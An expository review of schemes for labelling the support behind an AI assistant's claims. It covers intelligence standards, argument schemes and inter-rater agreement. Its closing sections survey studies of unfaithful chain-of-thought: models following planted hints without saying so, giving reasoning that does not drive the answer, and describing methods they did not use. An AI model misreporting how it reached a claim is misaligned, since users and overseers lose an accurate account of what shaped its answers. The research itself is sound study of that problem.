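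Single reviewers apply these standards inconsistently. ODNI's unpublished rating scale has four levels for most of the standards, from poor to excellent. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) gave a slightly adapted version to 15 people who had or were studying for postgraduate degrees, mostly in the humanities. After two hours of training, each person rated the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The researchers measured agreement from 0 to 1, with anything below 0.40 counting as poor. For total scores, agreement was 0.366 for a single rater, 0.608 for the average of three raters and 0.897 for the average of all fifteen. For individual standards, single raters' agreement was fair at best.

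The raters graded whole reports, and none of them was an intelligence reviewer, so the figures don't measure how often two people would put the same label on the same sentence. The raters' complaints are more useful to a builder. One felt that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the writer had done it badly. Van Gelder, who belonged to the same research group, explains why the third standard invites this. To judge it properly, a rater has to work out what the report assumes, which is hard, and a tired rater may only check that the report draws some such distinction. Anyone who evaluates an assistant by counting its labels will also reward labelling that is done badly.

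In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), an American intelligence analyst, considered whether generative AI could meet the third standard. The tool would have to cite its documents, mark what it took directly from them, give the basis for any characterization, and distinguish between information, assumptions and judgments. For example, if a surveillance team reports that a driver ran red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside, writing that the driver "drove evasively" is an interpretation. McMahon thought that AI tools "may well be able to meet these standards" but reported no test. He proposed amending the directive to require analysts who use AI to rely on their own judgment and explain their reasoning. The tools of 2024 are long out of date, but the requirements are less so because they describe the answer rather than the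 model.

### Eighteen kinds of support

A much longer list comes from Muehlhauser (2017), in *Reasoning Transparency*, a guide for writers published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It asks writers to indicate how confident they are in their major claims and what support they have for them. It names 18 kinds of support, grouped here by subject:

| Subject | Kinds of support |
|---|---|
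| The writer's own work | Another detailed analysis |
| Studies | Read carefully or only skimmed, and in each case by a writer who feels either qualified or only weakly able to assess them (four kinds) |
| Checkable facts | Sources easy to provide; sources hard to provide |
| Expert opinion | The writer is comfortable assessing it; the writer can't easily assess it |
| Impressions | A vague impression from reading or conversation; a general intuition about how the world works |
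| Arguments | Simple and robust; simple but questionable; complex but strong; complex and questionable |
| Logic | Follows from other supported claims and background knowledge |
| Memory | A forgotten source that seemed trustworthy at the time |
| Mixture | Any combination of these |

Few of these are kinds of inference. The list includes deduction but not statistical generalization or analogy. Most of the labels describe how hard the writer looked and how well the writer could judge what they found. That information is useful from a human author. For example, Muehlhauser's report on insomnia treatments introduces one claim about measuring sleep with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", so readers know how much weight to give it. But readers could not rely much on "skimmed" from an assistant unless the software had recorded which pages the model opened, and they could rely even less on "feels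 qualified".

A label for claims whose source has been forgotten suits assistants better, because it fits much of what a model learns in training. Muehlhauser suggests that writers who don't recall where a claim came from admit this but say they "believe it would be straightforward to verify" it.

Muehlhauser offers this as advice from experience and cites no test of it. The charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed a group that distributes mosquito nets, in a report that has 125 endnotes and gives a basis for nearly every substantive claim. Muehlhauser thinks most writers should not go to that much trouble and should concentrate on the claims that matter most to their conclusions. An assistant could label every claim with little effort, but its readers would still have to read the labels.

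### Argument patterns and their questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton and colleagues catalogued about sixty *argumentation schemes*, common patterns of argument that give their conclusions provisional support. Each scheme has a list of *critical questions* about the ways in which that pattern can fail. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, a proposed format for recording the reasoning of AI systems, summarise the questions for several schemes. For an argument from expert opinion, they include:

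- Does the source have real expertise, and does it cover this subject?
- What precisely did the expert claim?
- Is the expert trustworthy, or is there a reason to suspect bias?
- Do others in the field say the same?
- What evidence stands behind the claim?

For an argument from analogy, they are:

- Do the two cases match in ways that bear on the conclusion?
- Do they differ in any way that matters?
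- Is there a counter-analogy, a similar case that points the other way?

The schemes divide testimony more finely than any of the other lists. They treat expert opinion, witness testimony and popular opinion as separate patterns, and each needs its own questions. Witness testimony depends on whether the person was in a position to see what happened, and their qualifications may not matter.

Chang and Chang combine the schemes with a coarser layer of ten reasoning families, each with a standard and a typical failure, such as a biased sample for statistics or a superficial likeness for analogy. The answers to a scheme's questions must meet the family's standard. Chang and Chang want a system to settle the type of a claim before testing it, since the type determines the test. Their paper proposes a design and reports no results on how reliably people or models can assign the types.

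### Few labels or many

The simplest set that covers most of an assistant's answer has three labels: *looked up*, *worked out* and *judged*. *Looked up* covers testimony, and *worked out* covers deduction. *Judged* covers statistical generalization, analogy and inference to the best explanation, because the conclusions of all three go beyond their premises.

People could learn three such words quickly. The set also avoids some of the hardest decisions, such as whether the inference about grey elephants extends a frequency or explains an observation, because it is "judged" either way. Software can record which documents the model opened and which calculations it ran, so the other two labels need not depend on the model's self-report.

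Using fewer labels can also raise a program's measured accuracy without improving the program. In an invented example, a program sorts 100 claims into the four kinds of support and gets 70 right, and 15 of its 30 mistakes confuse statistical generalization with analogy. Merging those two labels raises its score to 85. Builders should therefore be wary of comparing accuracy across label sets of different sizes.

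The case for finer labels is that "judged" is least useful for the claims readers most need help assessing. A claim based on a survey of 500 houses and one based on a story about a neighbour would both be labelled "judged", although readers should ask about the sample in the first case and about differences between the two houses in the second. "Looked up" is also too broad, since it covers both an official tariff and a seller's promise. Specific information did help people in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, but that information was correct. A wrong specific label could do more harm than a vague one, because a reader who sees "statistical" on an analogy will ask about sample size and may never think to compare the cases.

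The three-label set has two faults. First, none of its labels fits a claim that the model makes from training without giving any support. For example, if the assistant states the boiling point of water from training, it hasn't looked it up, and "judged" is a strange description. A fourth label, such as *no source given*, would fix that. Second, "looked up" and "worked out" describe what the assistant did, so many readers will take them as accounts of how it actually reached the claim, as Kim and colleagues found with ordinary explanations. A builder who knows only the stated support should prefer wording such as "from a source" and "follows from these figures".

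| Coarse label | Finer kinds inside it | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| From a source | Expert, witness, official record, interested party | Whether the source was in a position to know, and what it gains |
| Follows from these figures | Arithmetic, logic | The inputs first, then the steps |
| Judgment | Statistical generalization, analogy, best explanation | The sample, the relevant differences or the rival explanations |
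| No source given | Material from training | Whether any good source supports it |

A reasonable rule is to split a label only if readers would check something different for each new label and two people labelling the same claims would usually agree on which one applies. Separating statistical generalization from analogy clearly meets the first condition, but a builder would have to measure agreement. Muehlhauser's distinction between strong and questionable complex arguments probably fails the second condition, because it depends on the reader. Sixty schemes are far too many to show users, but an assistant could use them internally to choose a question while displaying only "judgment".

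### Claims, steps and mixed support

The directive applies its categories to statements, while an argumentation scheme describes a step from premises to a conclusion. Suppose an assistant concludes that McMahon's driver was trying to lose a surveillance team. Its premises are the team's report of the driving and a manual that lists such driving as a way to detect followers. Both premises come from sources, but the step from them to the driver's purpose is a judgment, since someone lost or drunk might have driven the same way. Labelling each step would show this, but it would put three labels on one conclusion and thirty on an answer with ten such conclusions.

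One label per claim is easier to read, but it needs a rule for claims that rest on other claims. The safest rule is to label a claim "judgment" if it depends on any judgment. Almost every recommendation would then carry that label, which would accurately separate the advice from the facts behind it but wouldn't help readers tell one recommendation from another. The better compromise is to give each supporting claim a single label and keep the longer form, which names both a step and its weakest premise, for the main conclusion.

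Support can be mixed in two ways, and a row of labels would hide the difference. In the driving case, the conclusion loses its support if either the report or the manual is wrong. In other cases, each piece of support is a separate argument. If a survey and a neighbour's experience both favour a purchase, the survey still counts even if the neighbour's story turns out to be wrong. Nyāya philosophers valued this second arrangement, and looked for several converging sources when someone had challenged a belief. Muehlhauser's entry for "a combination" covers both, so readers can't tell from it what would happen if one part failed. Ordinary wording can make the difference clear. "Calculated from the survey" describes a premise that the claim needs, while "the survey, and separately a neighbour's experience" describes two arguments.

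### Naming the check

A label can name the kind of support, the check it calls for, or both. "Analogy" is short, but it only helps readers who know how analogies fail. Readers can use "Based on one similar house: does yours have the same radiators?" without knowing that. Naming the check also makes it harder to read the labels as a ranking, because "deduction" sounds more authoritative than "check the gas price". The history of evidentials suggests that people will find degrees of certainty in almost any set of markers.

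If every claim from a source came with the question "Is this source unbiased?", readers would probably stop noticing it, as Bo and colleagues expect them to do with a disclaimer that never changes. The critical questions therefore work best as templates that the assistant fills in with details of the case. The assistant might still choose an easy question over an important one, so a builder would have to test its choice of question as well as its choice of label.

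Readers also can't do some of the checks themselves. Few households can find out whether other experts agree about how long a compressor lasts. For those claims, it would be better for the label to name someone who could check, such as an independent heating engineer, than to ask the household a question it can't answer.

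## Classifying the argument that an answer gives

Software that labels the stated support for each claim in an answer has to split the text into claims, find each claim's premises, name the inference from the premises to the claim, and check the result. A mistake at one step usually causes mistakes in the next. Researchers have tested models on all of these steps, but mostly on proofs, science papers, court judgments and debates, and never with exactly the four kinds of support. The tests also cover only the written argument, which may not be what led the model to its answer.

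### Splitting the answer into claims

Many sentences contain several facts or arguments and need more than one label. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *ARCHE*, a test of whether models can recover the reasoning in scientific papers, and used GPT-4o to break 2,164 sentences into 5,418 separate facts and arguments, about 2.5 per sentence. Advice has the same problem. "Most pumps in houses like yours beat 3.75, and the maker says this one lasts 20 years" rests partly on a survey and partly on testimony, so a single label would be wrong for one half of the sentence.

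*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) splits text with a simple program that starts a new piece at words such as "therefore", "however" and "finally", and joins any piece shorter than 100 characters to the next one. On 545 chains of thought about graduate-level science questions, 91.5 per cent of the pieces matched a split made by GPT-5 Mini. Another 8.4 per cent contained more than one step, which is the worse mistake for labelling because one label then covers two claims. The program may do less well on finished advice, which probably has fewer of these words than a chain of thought. The researchers had to choose the words separately for each model, and no person checked GPT-5 Mini's split.

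### Finding the premises

Writers leave out much of what their arguments depend on. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, collected 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, a newspaper column, language models and other sources. Their system, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote about eight premises per argument, and GPT-5.2 classified 41 per cent of them as only implied. The share was 52 per cent in one debate handbook and 38 per cent in a large set of arguments written by models, so an assistant may leave a little less unsaid than a person. In the heat-pump answer, the forecast depends on the unstated premise that the surveyed houses resemble this one.

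The system works in a loop:

1. A model looks for fallacies, then writes the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion.
2. It translates the list into formal logic, and a solver checks whether the premises guarantee the conclusion.
3. The solver removes any premise that no proof needs, and the model translates the rest back into English.
4. A model acting as judge checks that the premises are accurate, that none is missing and that none is superfluous. If it finds a fault, the loop starts again with the judge's comments.

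The solver's approval is weak evidence about the original argument, because anyone can turn an argument into a valid deduction by adding the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." The heat-pump forecast would become: 400 of 500 monitored pumps beat 3.75; if 400 of 500 monitored pumps beat 3.75, then this one will; therefore this one will. This version is valid, but all the uncertainty is now in the second premise. Software that classified it would label a forecast "deduction". An earlier system that Ryu and colleagues tested recast 80.6 per cent of inductive arguments as deductive ones. A labeller should therefore name the inference before anyone adds a connecting premise.

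It also can't reserve "deduction" for arguments that are valid as written, because people leave premises out of deductions too. "The pump uses 3,600 kWh at 25p, so it costs £900 a year to run" omits the premise that the electricity company adds no other charges. That premise is a specific fact the household can look up on its bill, whereas the connecting premise in the forecast only restates the inference. A workable rule is to call a step a deduction if adding specific facts like this one is enough to make it valid.

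Small changes in wording can also change the kind of argument. The earlier system misstated premises in 44.2 per cent of its reconstructions, sometimes by making them too general. Ryu and colleagues give the example of "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" becoming "All medicines reduce cold symptoms." If "most pumps" became "all pumps" in the same way, a statistical generalization would look like a deduction.

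A builder may not need the whole loop. GPT-5.2, with a plain prompt and its highest reasoning setting, produced reconstructions about as faithful to the original as the full system's, winning 48.8 per cent of non-tied comparisons. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also ran the full system, but a human expert agreed with 89.2 per cent of a sample of its decisions. Neither validity nor faithfulness measures how often the system names the right kind of argument.

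### Naming the inference

*ARCHE* comes closest to testing the whole task. Ten models received the introductions to 70 *Nature Communications* articles, already split into claims, along with claims from the abstracts of the papers cited there. Each model had to arrange claims into steps leading to the article's main idea, add unstated premises, and mark every step as deduction, induction or abduction. It also had to label each premise's role, such as the general rule in a deduction or the case that falls under it. Three models then voted on whether each conclusion followed from its premises by the kind of inference named.

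The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, got 41.4 per cent of its steps right, and the average was 28.3 per cent. Many steps failed before the vote because they mixed roles, for instance by pairing the case from a deduction with the background knowledge from an abduction. GPT-4o got only 15.8 per cent of all its steps right but between 57 and 63 per cent of those without such errors, depending on the kind of inference. The mixed steps are more than formatting mistakes, since a model that combines the parts of two kinds of inference has not settled on either. But the overall score also depends on finding premises and reasoning well, so it can't show how often the label alone was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also part of the voting panel, although the panel matched human judgements more than 88 per cent of the time. All ten models are now well out of date.

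*Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado, 2026) uses a simpler task. Three open-weight models gave each of 1,126 short texts one main label: inference, analogy, contradiction, case analysis or none. Before choosing a label, they wrote down the claim, its support and the connection between the two. Each model labelled every text three times, and the most frequent of the nine answers became the final label.

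| Texts | Number | Inference | Analogy | Contradiction | Case analysis | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | 627 | 56.5% | 0.8% | 10.2% | 32.1% | 0.5% |
| Passages from human rights judgments | 400 | 83.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| Everyday policy arguments | 99 | 93.9% | 5.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These labels distinguish between proofs fairly well, but someone reading advice would learn almost nothing from them. "Inference" covered both strict deduction and arguments that a new fact could overturn, so the heat pump's break-even figure and the forecast from the survey would get the same label. The models were confident when they chose "inference", which suggests that they weren't choosing it only when nothing else fitted, a possibility the researchers had considered. On a scale from 1 (guessing) to 3 (clear), their average confidence was 2.93 for inference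 and 2.78 for analogy, the lowest of the four kinds of argument. These scores don't show that the confident labels were right.

No person checked the labels directly, but legal experts had already sorted the court passages by type of argument. In some passages, the court explains why an earlier case does not apply, which requires comparing the two cases. Soares de Lima and colleagues had decided in advance that these passages should count as analogy. The models labelled 11 of 22 that way, but only 4 of 79 passages that cited earlier cases as authority for a rule. The labels therefore depended on more than the presence of a citation, but the models missed half of the comparisons. If a household's assistant missed the comparison with the neighbour's house, the household would not be prompted to ask about the radiators.

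### Agreement beyond chance

When one label is very common, a useless labeller can look accurate. Suppose that 80 of 100 claims are inferences and 20 are analogies. A program that always answers "inference" agrees with the correct labels 80 per cent of the time and never finds an analogy. *Kappa* corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance a labeller achieves:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

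Chance agreement is the rate at which two labellers would agree if each kept its own mix of labels but assigned them at random. For this program it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Suppose another program uses "inference" 80 times and "analogy" 20 times, and 70 of the inference labels and 10 of the analogy labels are correct. Its observed agreement is also 0.8, but chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

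The problem is extreme for the everyday arguments in the cross-genre study, where a program that always answered "inference" would match the final label on 93 of the 99. All three models agreed on 79.2 per cent of the whole collection. Krippendorff's alpha, which can measure agreement among more than two labellers, was 0.712 overall but only 0.582 for the everyday arguments. The researchers warn that a dominant label lowers alpha even when raw agreement is high, so 0.582 doesn't mean that the models labelled badly. The low figure is still a warning for builders, because the rare labels are the ones from which readers would learn something new.

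*Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 and four human annotators agreed on which passages contained a step of inference. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 sort pieces of mathematical reasoning into eight operations, including deduction, arithmetic and recalling a formula. Banfi and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classify the link between two steps as inference, background information, observation, reflection on the reasoning, repetition or no link.

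| Work | Number of labels | Compared with | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unpredictable But Expected* | Two (present or absent) | Four people | Not given | 0.79 |
| Jeong and colleagues | Eight | Majority of three people | 76.2% of 84 pieces | 0.715 |
| Banfi and colleagues | Six | Majority of two people and a Claude model | 85.3% of 95 links | 0.82 |

Human annotators also disagreed with one another at times, with a kappa of 0.78 in *Unpredictable But Expected* and 0.666 in the experiment by Jeong and colleagues. The models therefore agreed with people roughly as well as people agreed with one another on these tasks, and no labeller can do much better than that until the categories become clearer.

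The result for Llama-3.1-8B is encouraging because the model is so small, but the test was narrow. All 95 links came from three chains of thought. Banfi and colleagues chose them so that most types appeared about equally often, which kept chance agreement to about 19 per cent. If one type dominated, as "inference" did in the everyday arguments, the same raw agreement would give a lower kappa. One of the two people was an author of the paper, and the other agreed with the model on 81.1 per cent of links. The model was most reliable on "inference", where the majority confirmed 18 of its 20 labels. But "inference" here meant that one step follows directly from another, which is close to deduction. None of the other labels distinguishes a survey from a comparison or from a manufacturer's claim.

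### Disagreements between taxonomies

Some disagreements come from the categories rather than the labellers. In *MME-Reasoning*, Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,188 picture-based questions into deduction, induction and abduction, placing analogy questions under induction and Sudoku under abduction. They accept that deduction can in theory solve a Sudoku, but argue that people usually try a number and see whether it works. That describes how people search for a solution, which can differ from the argument given in the finished solution. If an answer justifies each digit by ruling out all the others, the argument it gives is deductive, even if the solver guessed first.

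Philosophers also disagree about the border between induction and abduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, reports that some treat abduction as a type of induction, while others treat induction as a special case of abduction. Researchers have also defined the abduction task in different ways and reached opposite conclusions about it. One earlier survey called abduction the easiest of the three kinds of inference for language models, while a later study found that models often struggle with it. A builder therefore can't use a model's "abduction" score on one benchmark to predict how it would do under another definition.

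Under three of these schemes, the heat-pump answer would probably get the following labels:

| Claim and support | Soares de Lima and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Ryu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even is 3.75, from the bills | Inference | Deduction | Deduction |
| This pump will probably beat 3.75, from the survey | Inference | Induction | Induction |
| Heating will get cheaper, as it did next door | Analogy | Induction | Analogy |
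| The pump will last 20 years, because the maker says so | Inference or none | No category | No category |

The four general types that Ryu and colleagues use (deduction, induction, abduction and analogy) fit best, but they leave out testimony. Their system can instead use Walton's schemes, which cover testimony.

### Trust in the source

In Turkish, the choice of evidential also depends on how far the speaker trusts the source. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to finish sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …" and "According to the lady next door, the water …". Speakers used the plain ending *-di* in 48.5 per cent of answers when the source was trustworthy and 36.5 per cent when it wasn't. Their use of the indirect ending *-miş* rose from 23.1 to 33.9 per cent, and the other answers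 had neither ending. The information is second-hand in both cases, so the type of evidence alone doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers then gave 200 sentences to ten language models. When the models had to choose between the two endings, nine of them picked *-di* for trusted sources and *-miş* for doubtful ones between 50 and 58 per cent of the time, and the tenth almost never gave a usable answer. These scores are close to chance, but people would score only 58 per cent by the same rule, counting only their answers that used one of the two endings. The models differed more clearly from people in their inconsistency across prompts. One of them, Orbita, used *-di* less often for trusted sources under one prompt and more often under the other two. Only two models, both versions of Google's Gemma, leaned the same way as people under all three prompts. In the forced choice, no model's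 preference was statistically significant after Karakaş and Şimşek corrected for the number of models. Most of the models were small, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading assistants.

The human results matter more for support labels. If trust affects the choice of a verb ending, it could also affect the people who prepare the correct answers used to test a labeller. They might mark a respected agency's figure as a fact and a salesman's figure as testimony, even though both have the same kind of support. Their instructions should be to label both as testimony and record any doubts separately.

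### Testing a labeller before using it

A builder can't choose a labeller from these published figures, because the texts and categories are too different from an assistant's advice. The builder needs to test the labeller on the assistant's real answers, with at least two people labelling each claim independently. A random sample may contain too few claims with rare labels. If about 5 per cent of claims were analogies, as in the everyday arguments, a sample of 200 would include only about ten. The builder should add more analogies and report the results for each label as well as the overall score. The most important number is how often a claim marked "deduction" is one, because readers are likely to check those claims least.

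Running several models and comparing their labels is a cheap way to find doubtful cases. In the cross-genre study, the three models did not all give the same label for about a fifth of the texts. When models disagree about a claim, an assistant could show the broader label "judgment", or no label. This would not catch every mistake, because models that learned from much the same text can make the same mistakes.

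Even a good labeller will make mistakes that users see. If each label were independently right 85.3 per cent of the time, only about one in five answers with ten labelled claims would have every label right. Labelling only the two or three claims that determine the recommendation would show users fewer errors and make it practical for a slower, stronger model to check each label.

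## Whether a model can report how it reached a claim

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The study used circuit tracing, which breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret and maps which features influence which. One path in the model estimated the approximate total, while a parallel path used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1.

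That explanation is a valid argument for 95, but it falsely describes how the model reached the answer. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, and separately learned to do arithmetic using whatever internal methods gave the right sums. A model could learn support labels in the same way. It has seen many break-even figures with a division beside them, so it might call 3.75 "calculated" because people usually describe such figures that way.

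One sum can't show how often this happens, and Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that interpreting a single trace by hand can take one to two hours. Most researchers use quicker tests, changing the prompt or the reasoning to see what happens to the answer.

### Planted hints

The most common of these is the hint test, which has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
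2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to B, since the hint probably caused the change.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

If a model switches its answer to B on a professor's word and its reasoning doesn't mention the professor, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer. This bears on support labels because the model has relied on testimony, even if it then writes out a tidy proof.

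Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. The models leaned towards A on new questions and gave reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with six kinds of hint and two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate a more complete report.

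*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found much higher rates. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) found a similarly wide gap between two smaller models. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but counted every trial with a hint, even those in which the model ignored it.

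| Work | Models | Cases counted | Reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; DeepSeek-R1 | Changed answers | 25%; 39% |
| Young | 12 open-weight models | Changed answers | 39.7% to 89.9% |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-8B; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | Changed answers | 89.4%; 54.3% |
| Mehta | 11 models | All trials with a hint | 20.7% overall |

Mehta's figure therefore doesn't contradict the others. There is less reason for a model to mention a hint it didn't use. Part of the remaining variation comes from differences in measurement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

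Users of an assistant often see only the final answer, which reveals less than the reasoning about what influenced it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answers of the same 12 models separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". Among 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, such words appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4 per cent, and only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times, and none of its answers contained such a word.

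The presence of a relevant word is weaker evidence than an acknowledgement that the hint influenced the answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a relevant word was missing from both texts in only 2.4 per cent of cases. Yet a language model classified only 53.9 per cent of full chains of thought for this kind of hint as acknowledging its influence. The two methods differ in other ways too, but a chain of thought can easily mention the professor and still present the answer as independently reached.

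Ordering a model to report its influences doesn't solve the problem. Mehta told models to check for hints and state whatever they found, and the measured reporting rate rose from 20.7 to 100 per cent. But on questions with no hint, the measured rate was still 68.2 per cent. Accuracy fell by 15.9 points, and the models followed misleading hints more often. If one question in ten contained a hint, only about 14 per cent of the reports would be true at these rates. The real figure may be higher, because Mehta's program looked for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have counted a sentence saying there was no hint as a report. An instruction to label every claim has the same risk, since the model will produce a label whether or not it has any information about how it reached the claim.

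Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and 99.4 per cent of the replies were affirmative. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them, but the replies are weak evidence for this. The question was leading, and it came later in the same conversation, so a model could have looked back and found the hint.

Models may report harmful hints more readily than helpful ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful hints less than 2 per cent. Most influences on ordinary advice are helpful. If a household mentions that a neighbour's installer got a figure of about 3.75, and the assistant then arrives at 3.75, the assistant might present the figure as a fresh calculation.

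### Removing steps from the reasoning

A chain of thought can mention every hint and still have little to do with the answer. To test this, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time, gave it the rest and asked for the answer again. They call the share of deletions that change the answer *necessity*. They also showed the model each sentence alone, and call the share of sentences that bring back the original answer *sufficiency*. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including school mathematics and deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. These are five of the models:

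| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Necessity, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Deleting a step from Claude Opus's reasoning changed its answer less than 2 per cent of the time on 486 medical questions. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like this "decorative". They found that deletions changed answers most often in models trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) on reasoning tasks, and conclude that this training makes answers depend on the steps.

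The rates could be low even if the model used its stated reasoning. If a chain of thought gives two good reasons for an answer, deleting either one leaves the other, so the answer stays the same even if the model used both. The model can also reread the question and redo the missing step internally. Basu and Chakraborty respond that if a model had *k* independent routes to its answer, deleting a step could change the answer at most 1/*k* of the time, so GPT-5.4's rate of 0.1 per cent would require at least 1,000 routes, which they treat as absurd. But their inequality implies that *k* is at most 1,000, not at least 1,000, so the model could have had only two routes.

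Some of the high rates are also odd. Each film review has only two possible labels, so a model that guessed would return to its original answer about half the time. When o4-mini saw a single sentence of its reasoning, it returned to its original answer 1.6 per cent of the time. It may often have given no usable answer to the altered prompt, which would count as a changed answer and inflate its measured necessity. The same doubt applies to Kimi-K2.5, which scored 0 per cent on the reviews when asked to answer without reasoning. The researchers tried three formats and concluded that the model can't do the task without writing its steps, but a model that couldn't judge reviews would still get about half of them right by guessing.

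Jia and colleagues bring hint tests and step removal into one scheme. Information should travel from the prompt to the chain of thought and from there to the answer, with no shortcut from prompt to answer. The chain of thought then has to meet three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** someone who reads only the chain of thought can predict the answer.
- **Completeness:** once the reader has the chain of thought, the prompt adds almost nothing to the prediction.
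- **Necessity:** changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

Sufficiency here concerns the whole chain of thought, whereas Basu and Chakraborty measure it for single sentences. An unmentioned hint violates completeness, and decorative reasoning violates necessity. A chain of thought can meet one condition and fail another, so a model that passes one test may still be giving a false account. Results from the scheme also suggest that removal tests can mislead when used alone. When Jia and colleagues prevented the models from using their reasoning while answering, the answers of Qwen3-8B shifted less than those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B would therefore look less faithful by that measure, although it had mentioned its hints far more often.

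Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a study from September, avoid deletion. They stop a model after each step of its reasoning and let it finish 50 times from that point. The importance of a step is

(share of continuations that reach the original answer after the step) − (share that reach it before the step).

In one geometry problem, a step that checked the setup changed nothing, while a step that found a sign error in a point's position raised the share from about 52 to about 94 per cent. Both steps began almost identically, with a suspicion that there was an error somewhere. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95 per cent sure that it moves the share by more than 10 points. Only about 2 per cent of steps were consequential in Qwen3-1.7B's ordinary responses to mathematics problems.

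They then asked other models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. The best of these judges, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed on problems like those used for training. Models trained for the task did better, reaching about half of the maximum when the answer was wrong but only 10 to 20 per cent when it was correct. The problems were all mathematical and the reasoning came from small models, so larger assistants may write more transparently. Even so, software that labels a claim by finding the step in the chain of thought that settled it will often pick the wrong step.

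A step can have no importance by this measure and still be logically required. If a model would always work out part of a formula correctly, writing that part down doesn't change its chances of getting the answer right, but the argument fails without it.

### When the answer depends on the reasoning

Some researchers reply that these tests are unfair because the tasks are too easy. If a model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing out its reasoning, the reasoning it does write may not reflect what caused the answer. On a harder task, the model has to use the text as working memory, so the text has to roughly match the reasoning it uses. Du and colleagues cite two 2025 works, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task.

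Their own results fit this reply. The Qwen3 models' responses to the hardest competition problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while their responses to school problems did so less often. The effect of a hint also fits. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 per cent of its responses had a consequential step. With a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95 per cent of the time, and only 15 per cent of its responses had such a step. Once the hint had settled the answer, the rest of the reasoning, including any sentence that mentioned the hint, made little difference.

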